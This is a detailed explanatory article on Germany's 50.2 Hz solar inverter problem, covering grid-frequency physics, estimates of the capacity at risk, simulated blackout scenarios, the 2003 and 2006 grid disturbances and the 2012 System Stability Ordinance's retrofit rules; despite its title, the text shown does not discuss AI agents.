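# Germany's 50.2 Hz solar inverter retrofit and what it shows about correcting a whole fleet of AI agents

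## What was the 50.2 Hz problem, and how did it arise?

The 50.2 Hz problem was a flaw in the German rules for small electricity generators. From 2005/2006, those rules required every solar plant on the low-voltage network, the part of the grid that supplies homes and small businesses, to switch itself off immediately if the grid frequency rose from its normal 50 hertz (Hz) to 50.2 Hz. Solar plants supplied little power at the time, but by 2011 Germany had so many with this setting that a single disturbance on a sunny day could have shut off several times as much power as the European grid can lose at once and still keep running. That year, network operators and the solar industry agreed that new plants would get a different setting and that electricians would visit several hundred thousand old ones to retrofit them. A regulation of July 2012, the System Stability Ordinance, made the work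 on the old plants compulsory.

### Frequency, reserve and inverters

Alternating current in Europe goes through fifty cycles a second. Conventional power stations produce it with heavy rotating machines, whose speed sets the frequency. The grid stores next to no electricity, so generation has to match demand at every moment. When power stations feed in more than customers draw, the surplus energy goes into the rotors, which turn faster, and the frequency rises. When generation falls short, the rotors give up energy and slow down, and the frequency falls. The frequency at a wall socket therefore reflects the balance of the whole system. The continental European grid runs from Portugal to Poland and from Denmark to Turkey and feeds a load of 220 to 440 gigawatts (GW). Its frequency is the same everywhere, apart from effects that last less than a few seconds, according to ENTSO-E's *Dispersed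 Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014). ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission operators, the companies that run the high-voltage backbone. Distribution operators run the local networks below it.

Small deviations happen all day long, and primary reserve deals with them. Certain power stations keep some capacity free and raise or lower their output automatically, within seconds, in proportion to the deviation. The German economics ministry, in BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, puts the reserve for the European grid at 3 GW. A deviation of 0.1 Hz calls on half of it, as ENTSO-E explains, so a deviation of 0.2 Hz uses all of it:

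$$\Delta P = -3\ \text{GW} \times \frac{\Delta f}{0.2\ \text{Hz}}, \qquad |\Delta f| \le 0.2\ \text{Hz}$$

Here Δf is the deviation from 50 Hz and ΔP is the change in output that the reserve supplies. Among the faults that operators routinely plan for, the one that raises the frequency most is the failure of a direct-current link that is exporting 2 GW. By the formula, this failure should raise the frequency by 0.133 Hz. Recordings after such failures show a rise of at most about 0.135 Hz, according to ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012). Beyond a deviation of 0.2 Hz, the reserve is fully used, and operators regard the system as disturbed or in an emergency. The German rule set its trip threshold, the frequency at which a device disconnects itself from the grid, at exactly this limit, 50.2 Hz.

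A solar panel produces direct current, which an inverter turns into alternating current in step with the grid. A family house may need one inverter, and a barn roof may need several. An inverter has no rotor. Its electronics measure the voltage and frequency at the point of connection, and its software determines when to feed in, how much, and when to disconnect. Its response to a disturbance therefore depends on a few stored numbers.

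Low-voltage lines, at 230 and 400 volts, run along streets and into buildings. Medium-voltage lines, typically at 10,000 to 30,000 volts, feed the transformers at the end of the street, and larger plants such as solar parks and wind farms connect to them directly. About 70 per cent of German solar capacity was connected at low voltage in 2012, according to Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys. The two levels had separate rules, and the medium-voltage rules changed first. The inverter maker Fronius (2012), in training slides for electricians, dates the use of a power-frequency curve in medium-voltage plants to June 2010. An inverter following such a curve lowers its output gradually as the frequency rises, instead of switching off. At that time, new rooftop plants still disconnected abruptly at 50.2 Hz.

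### Why small generators had to disconnect early

Engineers had designed distribution networks for customers who only consume power. It came from large stations, so when an electrician opened a switch, everything behind it went dead. With generators on roofs, that was no longer certain. If a crew disconnects a street to repair a cable while the sun is shining, the solar plants there may keep feeding in. When their output is close to what the houses are using, the street can continue to run as an electrical island, and the cable that the crew believes to be dead is live. Nobody regulates voltage or frequency in such an island, which may damage appliances, and reconnecting it to the main grid when the two are not synchronized can damage equipment.

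An inverter can detect an open switch further up the line only indirectly, through changes in frequency. Generation and demand in a small island almost never match for long, so the frequency soon drifts. Engineers call this loss-of-mains detection, and ENTSO-E gives people's safety as the main reason for it. The tighter the frequency limits, the sooner the inverter detects the loss. Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, writes that distribution network operators once wanted small plants to disconnect at slight frequency deviations, for operating reasons.

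A second argument for the rule was that high frequency means the grid has too much power, and a generator that stops feeding in helps remove the surplus. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, by the testing and certification company DNV, calls the rule appropriate in itself because it prevents overproduction until primary reserve has had time to work.

While solar power was negligible, neither argument met with a serious objection. A thousand plants of 10 kilowatts (kW) each produce 10 megawatts at full output, a three-hundredth of the primary reserve, so grid operators would have had no reason to care if they all disconnected in the same second. A narrow limit was the obvious choice, because disconnecting a plant unnecessarily lost only a few minutes of output, while failing to disconnect it might have killed an electrician.

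### The rule and its successors

Döring dates the 50.2 Hz requirement to 2005/2006. It came from DIN VDE 0126-1-1, the standard for the automatic switch between a small generator and the low-voltage grid. In its 2012 assessment, ENTSO-E lists the February 2006 edition as the old German standard and adds that the threshold applied to all small low-voltage generators, solar or not. DNV instead discusses the problem under the medium-voltage guideline of June 2008. This seems to be a mistake, because the ministries, industry associations and transmission operators all treat the problem as mainly a matter of the low-voltage rules.

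The 2005 starting date is only approximate. *Systemstabilitätsverordnung in Kraft getreten* (2012), by the energy industry association BDEW, explains that the 2012 ordinance also covered large plants dating from as early as May 2001, so the ordinance's drafters evidently saw a risk in some older plants. ENTSO-E reports that small plants in Belgium with a disconnection device built to the German standard had the same 50.2 Hz limit, and that an estimate in the summer of 2010 put them at about 600 megawatts, half of the country's solar capacity.

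Manufacturers did not always set the devices to exactly 50.2 Hz. The monitoring unit in one Fronius series had a factory-set upper limit of 50.16 Hz, presumably so that measurement error would never keep an inverter connected above the legal limit. This put the trip threshold slightly closer to frequencies that the grid reaches in ordinary operation.

In April 2011 a voluntary transitional rule from VDE|FNN, the network forum of the German electrical engineering association VDE, allowed new low-voltage plants to replace the 50.2 Hz cutoff with either a power-frequency curve or a higher trip threshold. The permanent rule, VDE-AR-N 4105, appeared in August 2011 and prescribed the curve. According to Fronius, installers could follow either document for the rest of that year. The permanent rule was mandatory for all new solar plants from 1 January 2012, a date that the solar industry's association,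 BSW (2015), also gives.

ENTSO-E wrote in April 2012 that new German plants had been properly equipped since May 2011 and that the situation was no longer getting worse. That assessment was generous, since the rule for new plants was voluntary. The ordinance later covered plants that went into operation as late as December 2011, so its drafters evidently did not assume that every new plant had complied. Fronius told electricians that a plant from the transitional months was exempt only if its owner could prove that it complied.

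### How solar power outgrew its rulebook

The Renewable Energy Sources Act (EEG) guaranteed the owners of solar plants a fixed price for each kilowatt-hour they fed in, the feed-in tariff. It worked far better than planned. The government had expected, in consultation with the solar industry, 2.5 to 3.5 GW of new capacity a year, according to *Fragen und Antworten zur EEG-Reform* (2012), an information paper on the reform of solar support. The actual figure was 7.5 GW in each of the two preceding years, as the Social Democrats noted in a parliamentary motion of March 2012, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entschließungsantrag der Fraktion der SPD* (2012). With the total of about 25 GW that Fronius gives for the beginning of 2012, and the 31 GW that Döring gives for later that year, the growth looks like this:

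| Period | New solar capacity | Total at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2009 | | about 10 GW (by subtraction) |
| 2010 | 7.5 GW | about 17.5 GW (by subtraction) |
| 2011 | 7.5 GW | about 25 GW |
| 2012, part of the year | about 6 GW (by subtraction) | about 31 GW |

At the start of 2012, about 60 per cent of Germany's solar capacity was less than two years old. Almost all of the low-voltage part of this capacity had been installed under the 50.2 Hz rule, except for plants built in 2011 that already followed the new settings.

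Even the growth originally expected, 2.5 to 3.5 GW a year, would have made the rule dangerous. One year's new plants would have had about as much capacity as continental Europe's entire primary reserve. Some of them would have been on the medium-voltage network, and solar plants never all run at full output together, so the danger would have taken a few years to build up, but the boom left less time to notice it.

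Solar power's average share of German electricity understated the risk to the grid. Solar plants supplied just over 3.5 per cent of the country's electricity in the first half of 2011, according to VDE's *Nachrüstung von Solarstromanlagen zur Lösung der 50,2-Hz-Problematik geplant* (2011), the press release that announced the plan to refit old plants. That average includes nights and overcast days. The grid's stability depends on how much solar power is running at noon in clear weather, which was many times higher than the average suggested.

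### Nothing was broken

The inverters worked as their makers intended. VDE stressed that installers had always set them according to the rules in force, and nobody seems to have disputed this. An inspector could have tested any one of them, found that it disconnected promptly at 50.2 Hz, and correctly passed it.

The roughly 315,000 plants that experts in 2011 wanted to refit had a combined capacity of about 9 GW, an average of 29 kW each. If one such plant trips at full output, the grid loses power equal to about a hundred-thousandth of its primary reserve, but if a third of them do so in the same second, the loss equals the whole reserve. The danger came from the number of plants and the setting they shared. ENTSO-E likewise says that a single frequency threshold, applied to many units at once, can endanger the whole interconnected system.

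Spain had 3.9 GW of solar capacity, more than the primary reserve, but no 50.2 Hz problem. According to ENTSO-E, Spanish plants below 10 megawatts disconnected only above 51 Hz, and larger renewable plants disconnected at a series of different frequencies, so each step removed only part of the power. The smaller Spanish plants also shared a threshold, but it was much further from normal operation. Italy had a similar problem to Germany's, because its rules allowed 11.5 GW of small generation to disconnect at 50.3 Hz. Germany had both the largest solar fleet in Europe and the lowest threshold, so ENTSO-E saw the greatest need for action there.

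However, inverters differ slightly in how they measure frequency and how long they wait before they trip. ENTSO-E therefore expected that the plants would not all disconnect together if the frequency rose slowly, but it wanted detailed modelling before anyone relied on this. In a severe disturbance, the frequency rises so fast that differences of a few hundredths of a hertz separate the trips by very little time.

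### Who noticed, and why not sooner

No one person or company can clearly claim to have discovered the problem. Döring, whose firm co-wrote the main study of it, says that joint work on a solution for existing plants began in 2010. The four German transmission operators, the distribution operators, the solar association with several inverter manufacturers, and VDE|FNN all took part. They met in a working group on system security, which belonged to a platform of two federal ministries and the network regulator. The Belgian estimate also dates from the summer of 2010, so engineers outside Germany were counting their own exposed capacity at about the same time.

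The threat was recognised a little before the 2011 studies that the economics ministry's later account credits with revealing it. The transitional rule for new plants was in place by April 2011, five months before Ecofys and a power-plant institute at the University of Stuttgart presented their results to the ministries on 1 September. The remaining question, as described in the slides that summarise the work, *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), was whether the old plants needed refitting. The study found that they did, and the press release of 20 September made the finding public.

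Two earlier disturbances had given warning of the problem. On 28 September 2003, Italy lost its connection to the continental grid, and the power it had been importing became a surplus that pushed the frequency in the rest of the system above 50.2 Hz. On 4 November 2006, the grid split into three parts, and the frequency rose above 50.2 Hz in one that had too much generation. According to ENTSO-E, wind farms in that part disconnected automatically near the threshold and then reconnected without control, which brought some areas close to collapse. The 2006 event showed what small generators with the wrong settings might do, but both disturbances happened at night, when the few solar plants then installed had no output to lose.

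Between such events, the frequency stayed within 0.2 Hz of its normal value, and ENTSO-E notes that unsuitable settings can stay hidden as long as it does. The closest approach on record came after the problem was already known. On 13 December 2011, between 23:30 and 23:55, the frequency rose from 50.05 to 50.16 Hz without any fault on the grid. Some Fronius inverters were set at the factory to trip at 50.16 Hz, but solar panels were not generating at that hour, so no output was lost. ENTSO-E did not rule out the same drift in daytime, especially at a weekend.

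Testing did not reveal the problem either, because testers examined inverters one at a time. DNV argues that a test of the whole system, with real inverters wired to a simulated grid, would have exposed it before it became serious. DNV has an interest in recommending such tests, and multiplying the installed capacity by the share with the 50.2 Hz setting and comparing the result with 3 GW might have been enough. But different people held the figures for that calculation. Distribution operators had shaped many of the connection rules for the needs of their own networks, while transmission operators were responsible for the stability of the whole grid. ENTSO-E also found data on small generators hard to collect, and even in 2012 BDEW was preparing a questionnaire for plant owners because distribution operators lacked some of the information they needed for the retrofit.

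In 2012, ENTSO-E wrote that developments outside its responsibility were creating more and more risks to the secure operation of the grid, and that it had no effective means of controlling them. Its later paper, *Dispersed Generation Impact on Continental Europe Region Security* (2015), attributes the problem to a lack of suitable standards when the first small generators were installed. That is only half right for Germany, where people followed an existing standard, but its writers had the local network in mind.

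### How many plants were affected?

Published figures differ, partly because they count different things. A plant is an owner's whole installation at one site, which may contain one inverter or a dozen, and a hundred panels or more.

The figure of about 315,000 comes from the 2011 study. It counts the plants that the experts wanted to refit, which were low-voltage plants above 10 kilowatts of peak output that went into operation after 1 September 2005. It leaves out small rooftop plants on family houses, many of which had the same setting and kept it. More plants would therefore have disconnected at 50.2 Hz than anyone proposed to refit. ENTSO-E repeats the figure but mistakenly calls the plants "panels". A panel of that period produced a few hundred watts, so the combined output of 315,000 panels would have been too small to threaten the grid.

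Döring, writing after the ordinance came into force, puts the number of plants above 10 kW at about 400,000. The ordinance covered more plants than the study had. It added low-voltage plants above 100 kW that had started up since May 2001, and medium-voltage plants above 30 kW that had started up between May 2001 and the end of 2008. It also covered all plants above 10 kW connected to the low-voltage network before January 2012, including the many installed in the last months of 2011, after the study was finished. It counted neighbouring installations as one plant if they had started up within twelve months of each other, so two small rooftop installations could together exceed the 10 kW limit.

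These differences probably explain most of the gap, though no source sets out the calculation. The study's estimated timetable doesn't fit this explanation well. It was based on 8,500 to 11,000 refits a month and a total of three to four years. At that rate, 315,000 plants would take about two and a half to three years, while 400,000 would take about three to four. A number close to 400,000 may therefore already have been in use in 2011.

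Some sources give a figure of 500,000 plants, but it does not appear in the accounts of VDE, ENTSO-E, BDEW or Döring, and it does not match the scope of either the study or the ordinance. It may have been rounded up generously or may count something else, so it is safer not to use it.

Germany had about 860,000 solar plants of all sizes in 2010, and the retrofit excluded the smallest, so claims that "millions" of plants needed correction are wrong. The number of inverters is less certain, because none of these accounts gives a count. Fronius lists models whose type numbers, from 1700 to 5900, suggest ratings of roughly two to six kilowatts, and a 29 kW plant would need at least five of those. The 9 GW would have included 1.8 million inverters if each handled 5 kW, or 450,000 if each handled 20 kW. The ordinance, its deadlines and the electricians' appointments were all organized by plant.

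## How much power could have been lost, and what would have followed?

If the frequency had reached 50.2 Hz on a sunny day in 2012, German solar plants with a combined capacity of 9 to 14 GW would have disconnected within a fraction of a second. The European grid's designers planned for a sudden loss of 3 GW, known as the reference incident, which is equivalent to two nuclear units on the same busbar failing together. A loss several times larger would probably have caused automatic relays to cut off customers across the continent, and might have caused a general blackout. But the grid would have had too much power at that moment, so losing the first few gigawatts would have helped.

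### From surplus to shortage

Suppose it is noon on a sunny public holiday. Demand is low, and solar power has displaced many conventional power stations, so fewer heavy rotors are turning to resist changes in frequency. Generation slightly exceeds demand, and the frequency is 50.1 Hz, about what ENTSO-E recorded in normal operation around midday on 4 May 2012. Then a direct-current link exporting 2 GW to Britain fails, adding 2 GW to the continent's surplus.

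Whether this failure lifts the frequency to 50.2 Hz depends on the starting frequency and on demand. In ENTSO-E's simulations, there was practically no risk when the grid started at 50.0 Hz. At 50.05 Hz, the risk arose only when demand was very low, around 220 GW, but at 50.1 Hz it was real even at a typical demand of 360 GW. A measurement from 4 July 2012 is a little more reassuring. When the grid lost 2 GW of load at typical demand that day, the frequency rose by 0.08 Hz. The same rise from 50.1 Hz would have reached 50.18 Hz, just short of the threshold.

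When the frequency reaches 50.2 Hz and the inverters trip, the power stations that supply primary reserve should already have lowered their output by the full 3 GW. Where no better data are available, Döring, Beier and colleagues (2018), in *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen*, a simulation study for the economics ministry, assume that a solar inverter takes 190 milliseconds to measure the frequency and disconnect. The surplus of power becomes a shortage almost at once and the frequency falls, while the reserve needs several seconds to switch from lowering output to raising it.

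As the frequency falls, other small generators reach the thresholds at which they disconnect. Some plants outside Germany disconnect at 49.8 or 49.7 Hz. According to BMWi, 27 GW of installed capacity in Germany would have disconnected at 49.5 Hz, made up of wind farms, biomass plants, small hydroelectric plants and cogeneration units (which produce heat and electricity together). Each group that disconnects deepens the power shortage and pushes the frequency closer to the next threshold.

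Load shedding starts when the grid frequency falls to 49.0 Hz. Netzentwicklungsplan's *Auswirkungen reduzierter Schwungmasse auf einen stabilen Netzbetrieb* (2014), a paper by the German transmission operators, describes a scheme in which relays disconnect 5 per cent of the load at that frequency and more at each of six lower steps, until half the load is disconnected at 48.0 Hz. The relays take about 0.3 seconds to act. If the frequency still falls to 47.5 Hz, power stations disconnect too, and the system collapses.

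Load-shedding relays cut off whole local networks, including any solar plants in them. If a district draws 10 megawatts and its roofs supply 8, disconnecting it relieves the grid by only 2 megawatts. Load shedding therefore works less well in bright sunshine, which is when the grid would have needed it. In 2014, ENTSO-E concluded that until Germany and Italy finished their retrofits, the first step of load shedding would not be enough to stop a collapse when small generators were producing heavily.

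### What the estimates count

The ministry's figure of around 9 GW matches the capacity of the low-voltage plants above 10 kW that the 2011 study recommended refitting. The ministry describes this as the capacity that would shut down, but the figure excludes the smaller rooftop plants.

Döring, writing after the ordinance of July 2012, gives a worst case of up to about 14 GW but no breakdown. ENTSO-E's inventory lists 14.5 GW of German solar capacity that had a threshold of 50.2 Hz or slightly lower before the retrofit. Döring and colleagues also give 14.5 GW for the solar plants covered by the 2012 ordinance, though their figure includes some plants at higher voltages. Much of the solar capacity added in 2011 came too late for that year's study, so growth probably explains most of the gap between 9 and 14 GW. Small rooftop plants may explain some of the rest.

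The same table in the 2018 study puts the number of plants in the first retrofit programme at about 500,000, well above the 315,000 and 400,000 in the earlier accounts. The study does not explain the difference, but the higher figure is better sourced than it seemed.

These estimates all refer to installed capacity, but solar plants across a whole country never reach full output at the same time. ENTSO-E recommends assuming 75 per cent of installed capacity as a cautious maximum.

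| Estimate | Installed capacity | Output at 75 per cent | Output compared with the 3 GW reference incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMWi | 9 GW | 6.8 GW | 2.3 times |
| Döring | 14 GW | 10.5 GW | 3.5 times |

Döring writes that the loss would be more than four times 3 GW, which is true of the capacity but probably not of the output. ENTSO-E calculated that the continental grid could tolerate a sudden loss of 4.5 GW of output at 50.2 Hz. This limit is higher than the reference incident because the surplus that raised the frequency offsets part of the loss. The lower German estimate is still 50% above the limit.

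### A worked example

The swing equation relates the speed at which the frequency changes to the imbalance between generation and demand:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0}{T} \cdot \frac{\Delta P}{P_{\text{load}}}$$

Here f₀ is 50 Hz, ΔP is generation minus demand, and P_load is the size of the system. T expresses its inertia as a time, roughly how long the machines would need to go from standstill to normal speed if a power equal to the whole load drove them. The example uses these values:

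- The system has a load of 220 GW, ENTSO-E's low-demand case.
- T is 10 seconds, the value that the transmission operators use for a grid with mostly conventional power stations.
- Demand falls by 2 per cent for each hertz that the frequency falls, because many motors slow down with it. At 220 GW this gives 4.4 GW per hertz.
- The reserve stands at minus 3 GW at 50.2 Hz and can rise to plus 3 GW at 49.8 Hz, a range of 6 GW. It responds with a lag of 7 seconds, as in the 2018 study, which means that it completes about 63 per cent of a sudden change in that time.

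Suppose the frequency is momentarily steady at 50.2 Hz when the inverters switch off L gigawatts of output. If R is the change in reserve power from that moment on, the imbalance is

$$\Delta P = R + 4.4\,(50.2 - f) - L, \qquad 0 \le R \le 6$$

At the first instant, neither the reserve nor demand has responded. For a loss of 9 GW, the frequency therefore starts to fall at 50/10 × 9/220, or about 0.20 Hz per second. It passes 49.8 Hz after 2.3 seconds, when the power stations have supplied less than 1 GW of their 6 GW. Solving the equation for all three losses, on the assumption that no other generator disconnects and no relay sheds load, gives these results:

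| Output lost | Initial fall | Time to reach 49.5 Hz | Lowest frequency | Frequency after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GW | 0.07 Hz/s | not reached | 49.95 Hz | 50.05 Hz |
| 9 GW | 0.20 Hz/s | 5.1 s | 49.28 Hz | 49.52 Hz |
| 14 GW | 0.32 Hz/s | 2.6 s | 48.34 Hz | 48.38 Hz |

A loss of 3 GW does no harm and even helps, because it removes most of the original surplus. A loss of 3.9 GW would bring the frequency back to exactly 50 Hz. The rule was meant to have this effect.

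If 9 GW were lost, the calculated frequency would stay above 49.0 Hz, the level at which load shedding starts. The real frequency would fall further, because it would cross 49.5 Hz after about five seconds, and wind farms and other small generators set to disconnect at that threshold would then do so. If 14 GW were lost, the frequency would reach 49.0 Hz after 5.6 seconds even without those disconnections. The first step of load shedding would then cut off about 11 GW of demand.

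The loss of solar output alone would take the frequency below 49 Hz if it exceeded about 10.6 GW. Döring's 14 GW of capacity, running at 75 per cent output, would mean a loss of 10.5 GW and a lowest frequency of 49.02 Hz. The result also depends heavily on how much demand falls as the frequency drops. If demand falls by 1 per cent per hertz, the value in the 2018 study, a loss of 9 GW would eventually take the frequency to 48.84 Hz, even if no other generator disconnected.

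Two checks on these numbers point in opposite directions. For the loss of 2 GW of load at typical demand, the equation gives a rise of 0.12 Hz, but the recorded rise in July 2012 was 0.08 Hz, so the real grid may be stiffer than the example assumes. At low demand, ENTSO-E's more detailed model gives a larger drop than the equation does, to just above 49.7 Hz after a loss of 4.5 GW, compared with 49.83 Hz. The example is good enough to separate a harmless loss from a dangerous one, but not to predict a frequency to a tenth of a hertz.

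ENTSO-E considered events after the first load shedding unpredictable, because sudden changes in power flow can overload lines and split the grid. To estimate the damage roughly, it assumed that relays would cut off a tenth of a 220 GW load and valued each undelivered kilowatt-hour at 40 euros. The loss to society would then be 880 million euros per hour of interruption.

### What would happen when the plants came back

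Inverters reconnect automatically once the frequency returns to normal. Döring and colleagues assume delays of 60 to 600 seconds, depending on the technology. If many plants use the same delay, they reconnect at the same time, and the grid suddenly has too much power again.

In the worked example, 9 GW returning at once at 50 Hz would raise the frequency by 0.2 Hz in about a second. The inverters would then trip again and wait, and the cycle could repeat a few minutes later. The grid would probably be weaker each time, with some customers cut off and some power stations out of service. This cycle is an inference from the arithmetic, and differences between inverters would probably make it less synchronized after a round or two.

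ENTSO-E proposed rules that would prevent this. A plant should reconnect only after the frequency has stayed between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz for 60 to 300 seconds, and should then raise its output by no more than 20 per cent of its maximum per minute. A 9 GW fleet would then add at most 1.8 GW a minute and need at least five minutes to return to full output. ENTSO-E points out that there are far too many plants for control rooms to reconnect them by hand.

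### The disturbances of 2003 and 2006

The Italian blackout of 28 September 2003, which began with an overloaded transmission corridor, was the first of the two disturbances that raised the frequency in Germany to 50.2 Hz. In the worked example, holding a lightly loaded grid at that frequency takes a lasting surplus of 3.9 GW, which can arise when a large country suddenly stops importing power. The blackout shows that the grid could reach the threshold, but it is little evidence of how small plants would behave there, because the German low-voltage rule did not exist yet.

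On the evening of 4 November 2006, the transmission operator E.ON Netz switched off a double high-voltage line in northern Germany, earlier than planned and without properly checking whether the remaining lines could cope with another failure. At about 22:10 an overloaded line between two substations tripped. The operators at its two ends had used limits for it that differed by almost 30 per cent (Schmieg 2007, *Intelligente Lösungen für die Netzintegration Erneuerbarer Energien*). More lines tripped within seconds, and the continental grid broke into three parts. UCTE (2006), the association of transmission operators that preceded ENTSO-E, called it the most severe disturbance in its history.

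The border between two of the parts ran through Germany, so Döring's remark that the frequency there rose to 50.2 Hz applies to only some of the country. EPRG (2024), an energy research group in Cambridge, reproduces UCTE's figures:

| Part of the grid | Imbalance | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| West | 8.9 GW too little | 49.0 Hz |
| North-east | 10 GW too much | 51.4 Hz |
| South-east | 0.8 GW too little | 49.7 Hz |

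In the west, the falling frequency caused generators producing 10.7 GW to disconnect, which was more than the original shortage. About 40 per cent of the lost generation was wind power. Sixty per cent of the wind plants and 30 per cent of the cogeneration plants tripped. More than 15 million households lost their supply. A shortage had therefore already caused a larger one once, as in the worked example, though this case involved low-frequency thresholds rather than high-frequency ones, and wind power rather than solar.

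Schmieg explains the lost wind power, which he puts at 4.9 of 6.5 GW, differently. He argues that relays disconnected whole local networks, including the generators in them as well as the customers. However, UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* describes generators on the distribution networks tripping in the first moments and adding to the shortage. They could hardly have added to it if load shedding had been the only cause of their disconnection, so both effects probably contributed. Only 0.7 GW of the lost wind power was in Germany, while Spain and Portugal together lost about 3.3 GW.

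In the north-east, wind farms reconnected without control, which prolonged the surplus and overloaded lines. Most transmission operators had no live data on generators in the distribution networks, so they couldn't see how much power was returning. The operators took 38 minutes to reconnect the three parts of the grid and almost two hours to restore normal operation everywhere.

Had the split come in daytime, Schmieg estimated, load shedding would have disconnected well over 1 GW of solar output as well.

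UCTE recommended that small generators on distribution networks, including existing plants, meet the same requirements for frequency deviations as generators on the transmission network. This would have dealt with the problem early. According to Schmieg, the final report came out at the end of January 2007. Germany did not order the refit of its old solar plants until five and a half years later.

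### Do low demand and strong sun coincide?

ENTSO-E's simulations combined low demand of 220 GW with very high output from small generators. Döring and colleagues object that demand is usually lowest at night, when solar plants produce nothing. They argue that such worst cases can show whether a danger exists but not how often it occurs, and that they tend to overstate it.

ENTSO-E argued that the likelihood of such an incident should not matter. It compared grid security with fire stairs, which a building needs however unlikely a fire is, and insisted that the system must survive the reference incident at all times. It did estimate that the risk of needing more than 3 GW of primary reserve had risen from once in 32.5 years in 2002 to once in 20.9 years in 2011, mainly because power stations changed their output together when trading periods ended. Its cost calculation then assumed a partial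 blackout once in twenty years, which is too often because many such shortfalls would occur in the dark, when there is no solar output to lose.

The 2018 study replaced the single worst case with a whole year. The Stuttgart researchers simulated all 8,760 hours, using the continent's hourly electricity consumption in 2015 and solar and wind output based on the weather of the same year. Sunshine and demand therefore coincided only as often as they had in reality. For other small generators, such as hydroelectric and cogeneration plants, the researchers kept a pessimistic assumption of constant full output. Their model treated the grid as one point with a single frequency and ignored limits on individual lines. In every hour, it applied two possible failures separately:

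| Failure | Starting frequency | Result | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 3 GW of generation | 49.9 Hz | below 49.0 Hz in 341 hours | on 70 days, mainly weekends and holidays between 8:00 and 16:00 |
| Loss of 2 GW of load through a failed export link | 50.1 Hz | above 50.2 Hz in nearly 400 hours, none of them dangerous | only at night |

Only the failed export link is relevant to the 50.2 Hz setting, and in that case the objection largely holds. The frequency rose above 50.2 Hz only in hours of low demand at night, when at most 650 MW of generation disconnected. Plants with this threshold still had a combined capacity of about 12 GW across the continent, but 11.4 GW of that was solar, which generates nothing at night.

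A loss of generation gives the opposite result. Low demand and strong sun do coincide at weekends and on holidays, and solar plants with thresholds between 49.5 and 49.8 Hz made an ordinary failure worse until load shedding became necessary. The 341 hours at risk are about 4 per cent of the year, and a blackout in any of them would also require the loss of 3 GW of generation with the frequency already at 49.9 Hz. An extra 500 megawatts of primary reserve cut the hours at risk to fewer than 30, and an extra 1,000 megawatts eliminated them. ENTSO-E had argued in its position paper that extra reserve acts too slowly to replace a retrofit, but by 2018 the German and Italian retrofits had already removed much of the danger.

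The simulation used the fleet of late 2017, after the work on German low-voltage plants, so its results do not measure the danger in 2011. They still help to judge it, because the number of inverters set to 50.2 Hz affects only what happens once the frequency reaches that level, not whether a failure raises it that far. A failed export link would therefore probably seldom have triggered the German plants in daylight in 2011 either. ENTSO-E's model reached 50.2 Hz at typical demand from the same starting point, but the smaller rise measured in July 2012 supports the later result.

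Döring and colleagues warned that the danger would return if the grid had less inertia, if reserve was unavailable, or if a larger disturbance struck. To illustrate this, they constructed a case outside their year of data, with a load of about 225 GW, 80 GW of output from small generators and an inertia constant of 8 seconds. After a loss of 2 GW of load, nearly 6 GW of generation disconnected at 50.2 Hz. Twelve seconds after the original failure, the frequency fell below 49.5 Hz. At that point the output at risk of disconnecting reached nearly 17 GW, and only load shedding could contain the fall.

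The German plants could most plausibly have tripped together at noon in a larger disturbance, such as a grid split. Both events that had taken the frequency in Germany to 50.2 Hz were of this kind. Döring and colleagues expected splits to leave parts of the grid with imbalances of 20 per cent of consumption, far more than primary reserve can cover. They found that automatic disconnection in a part with too much power could steady the frequency or upset it further, depending on the size of the surplus and the plants' output at that moment, and that nobody could reliably calculate the outcome in advance.

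## How did the retrofit change the inverters' behaviour?

The System Stability Ordinance was meant to stop the larger old solar plants from all switching off at 50.2 Hz, without making anyone buy a new inverter. Inverters that could follow a power-frequency curve were set to do so, and now lower their output gradually as the frequency rises. Many others could only switch off, so they were given different trip thresholds between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz and now disconnect in small groups as the frequency rises. Inverters that allowed neither change kept the old setting.

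### Four remedies in order of preference

The current text of the ordinance, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012), deals with low-voltage plants in section 4. Distribution operators must ensure that each inverter gets the first remedy on this list that it can take:

1. The inverter meets the relevant parts of VDE-AR-N 4105, the August 2011 standard for new low-voltage plants, including its power-frequency curve.
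2. If that would require replacing the inverter, it follows the older power-frequency curve in the June 2008 guideline for medium-voltage plants.
3. If the older curve would also require a replacement, the inverter gets a new fixed trip threshold.
4. If even a new threshold would require a replacement, the duty to retrofit lapses.

The list is the same in the original version published in the federal gazette, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung zum Erlass der Systemstabilitätsverordnung und zur Änderung der Anreizregulierungsverordnung* (2012), so later amendments did not change it.

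An inverter gets a lesser remedy only if the better one would require replacing it. If the maker offers new software with the 2011 curve, the inverter has to get that software, even if changing one number would be quicker. An inverter that can only run normally or switch off gets a new threshold if its threshold is adjustable, and otherwise stays as it is. Unless the inverter would have to be replaced, the cost of the work makes no difference. In 2015 the government extended the ordinance to wind, hydroelectric, biomass and cogeneration plants. Their owners could also claim relief if the work would burden them as heavily as replacing the generator or the power electronics.

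ENTSO-E calculated that the grid could tolerate a sudden loss of 4.5 GW at 50.2 Hz, so leaving some inverters unchanged was defensible. But the small rooftop plants outside the ordinance already used up part of this margin, so few other inverters could be exempted.

The order of preference came from the 2011 study. Its German slides, VDE's *Studie zur 50,2Hz-Problematik* (2011), list the same three technical solutions in the same order. According to the slides, about a third of the capacity, or 4 GW, would get one of the two curves, and about two thirds would get the fallback, a fixed threshold. A third of 9 GW is only 3 GW, so at least one of these figures is rough, but either way the experts expected most of the capacity to get the fixed threshold.

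Plants that already followed the transitional rule of 2011 were exempt. In the others, the ordinance also required inverters with the older curve or a new fixed threshold to stay connected until the frequency fell to 47.5 Hz, the level at which power stations disconnect too. Some plants have a separate protective switch between the inverters and the grid, which had to be set to limits of 47.5 and 51.5 Hz. A switch still set to 50.2 Hz would have cut off the whole plant regardless of how its inverters behaved.

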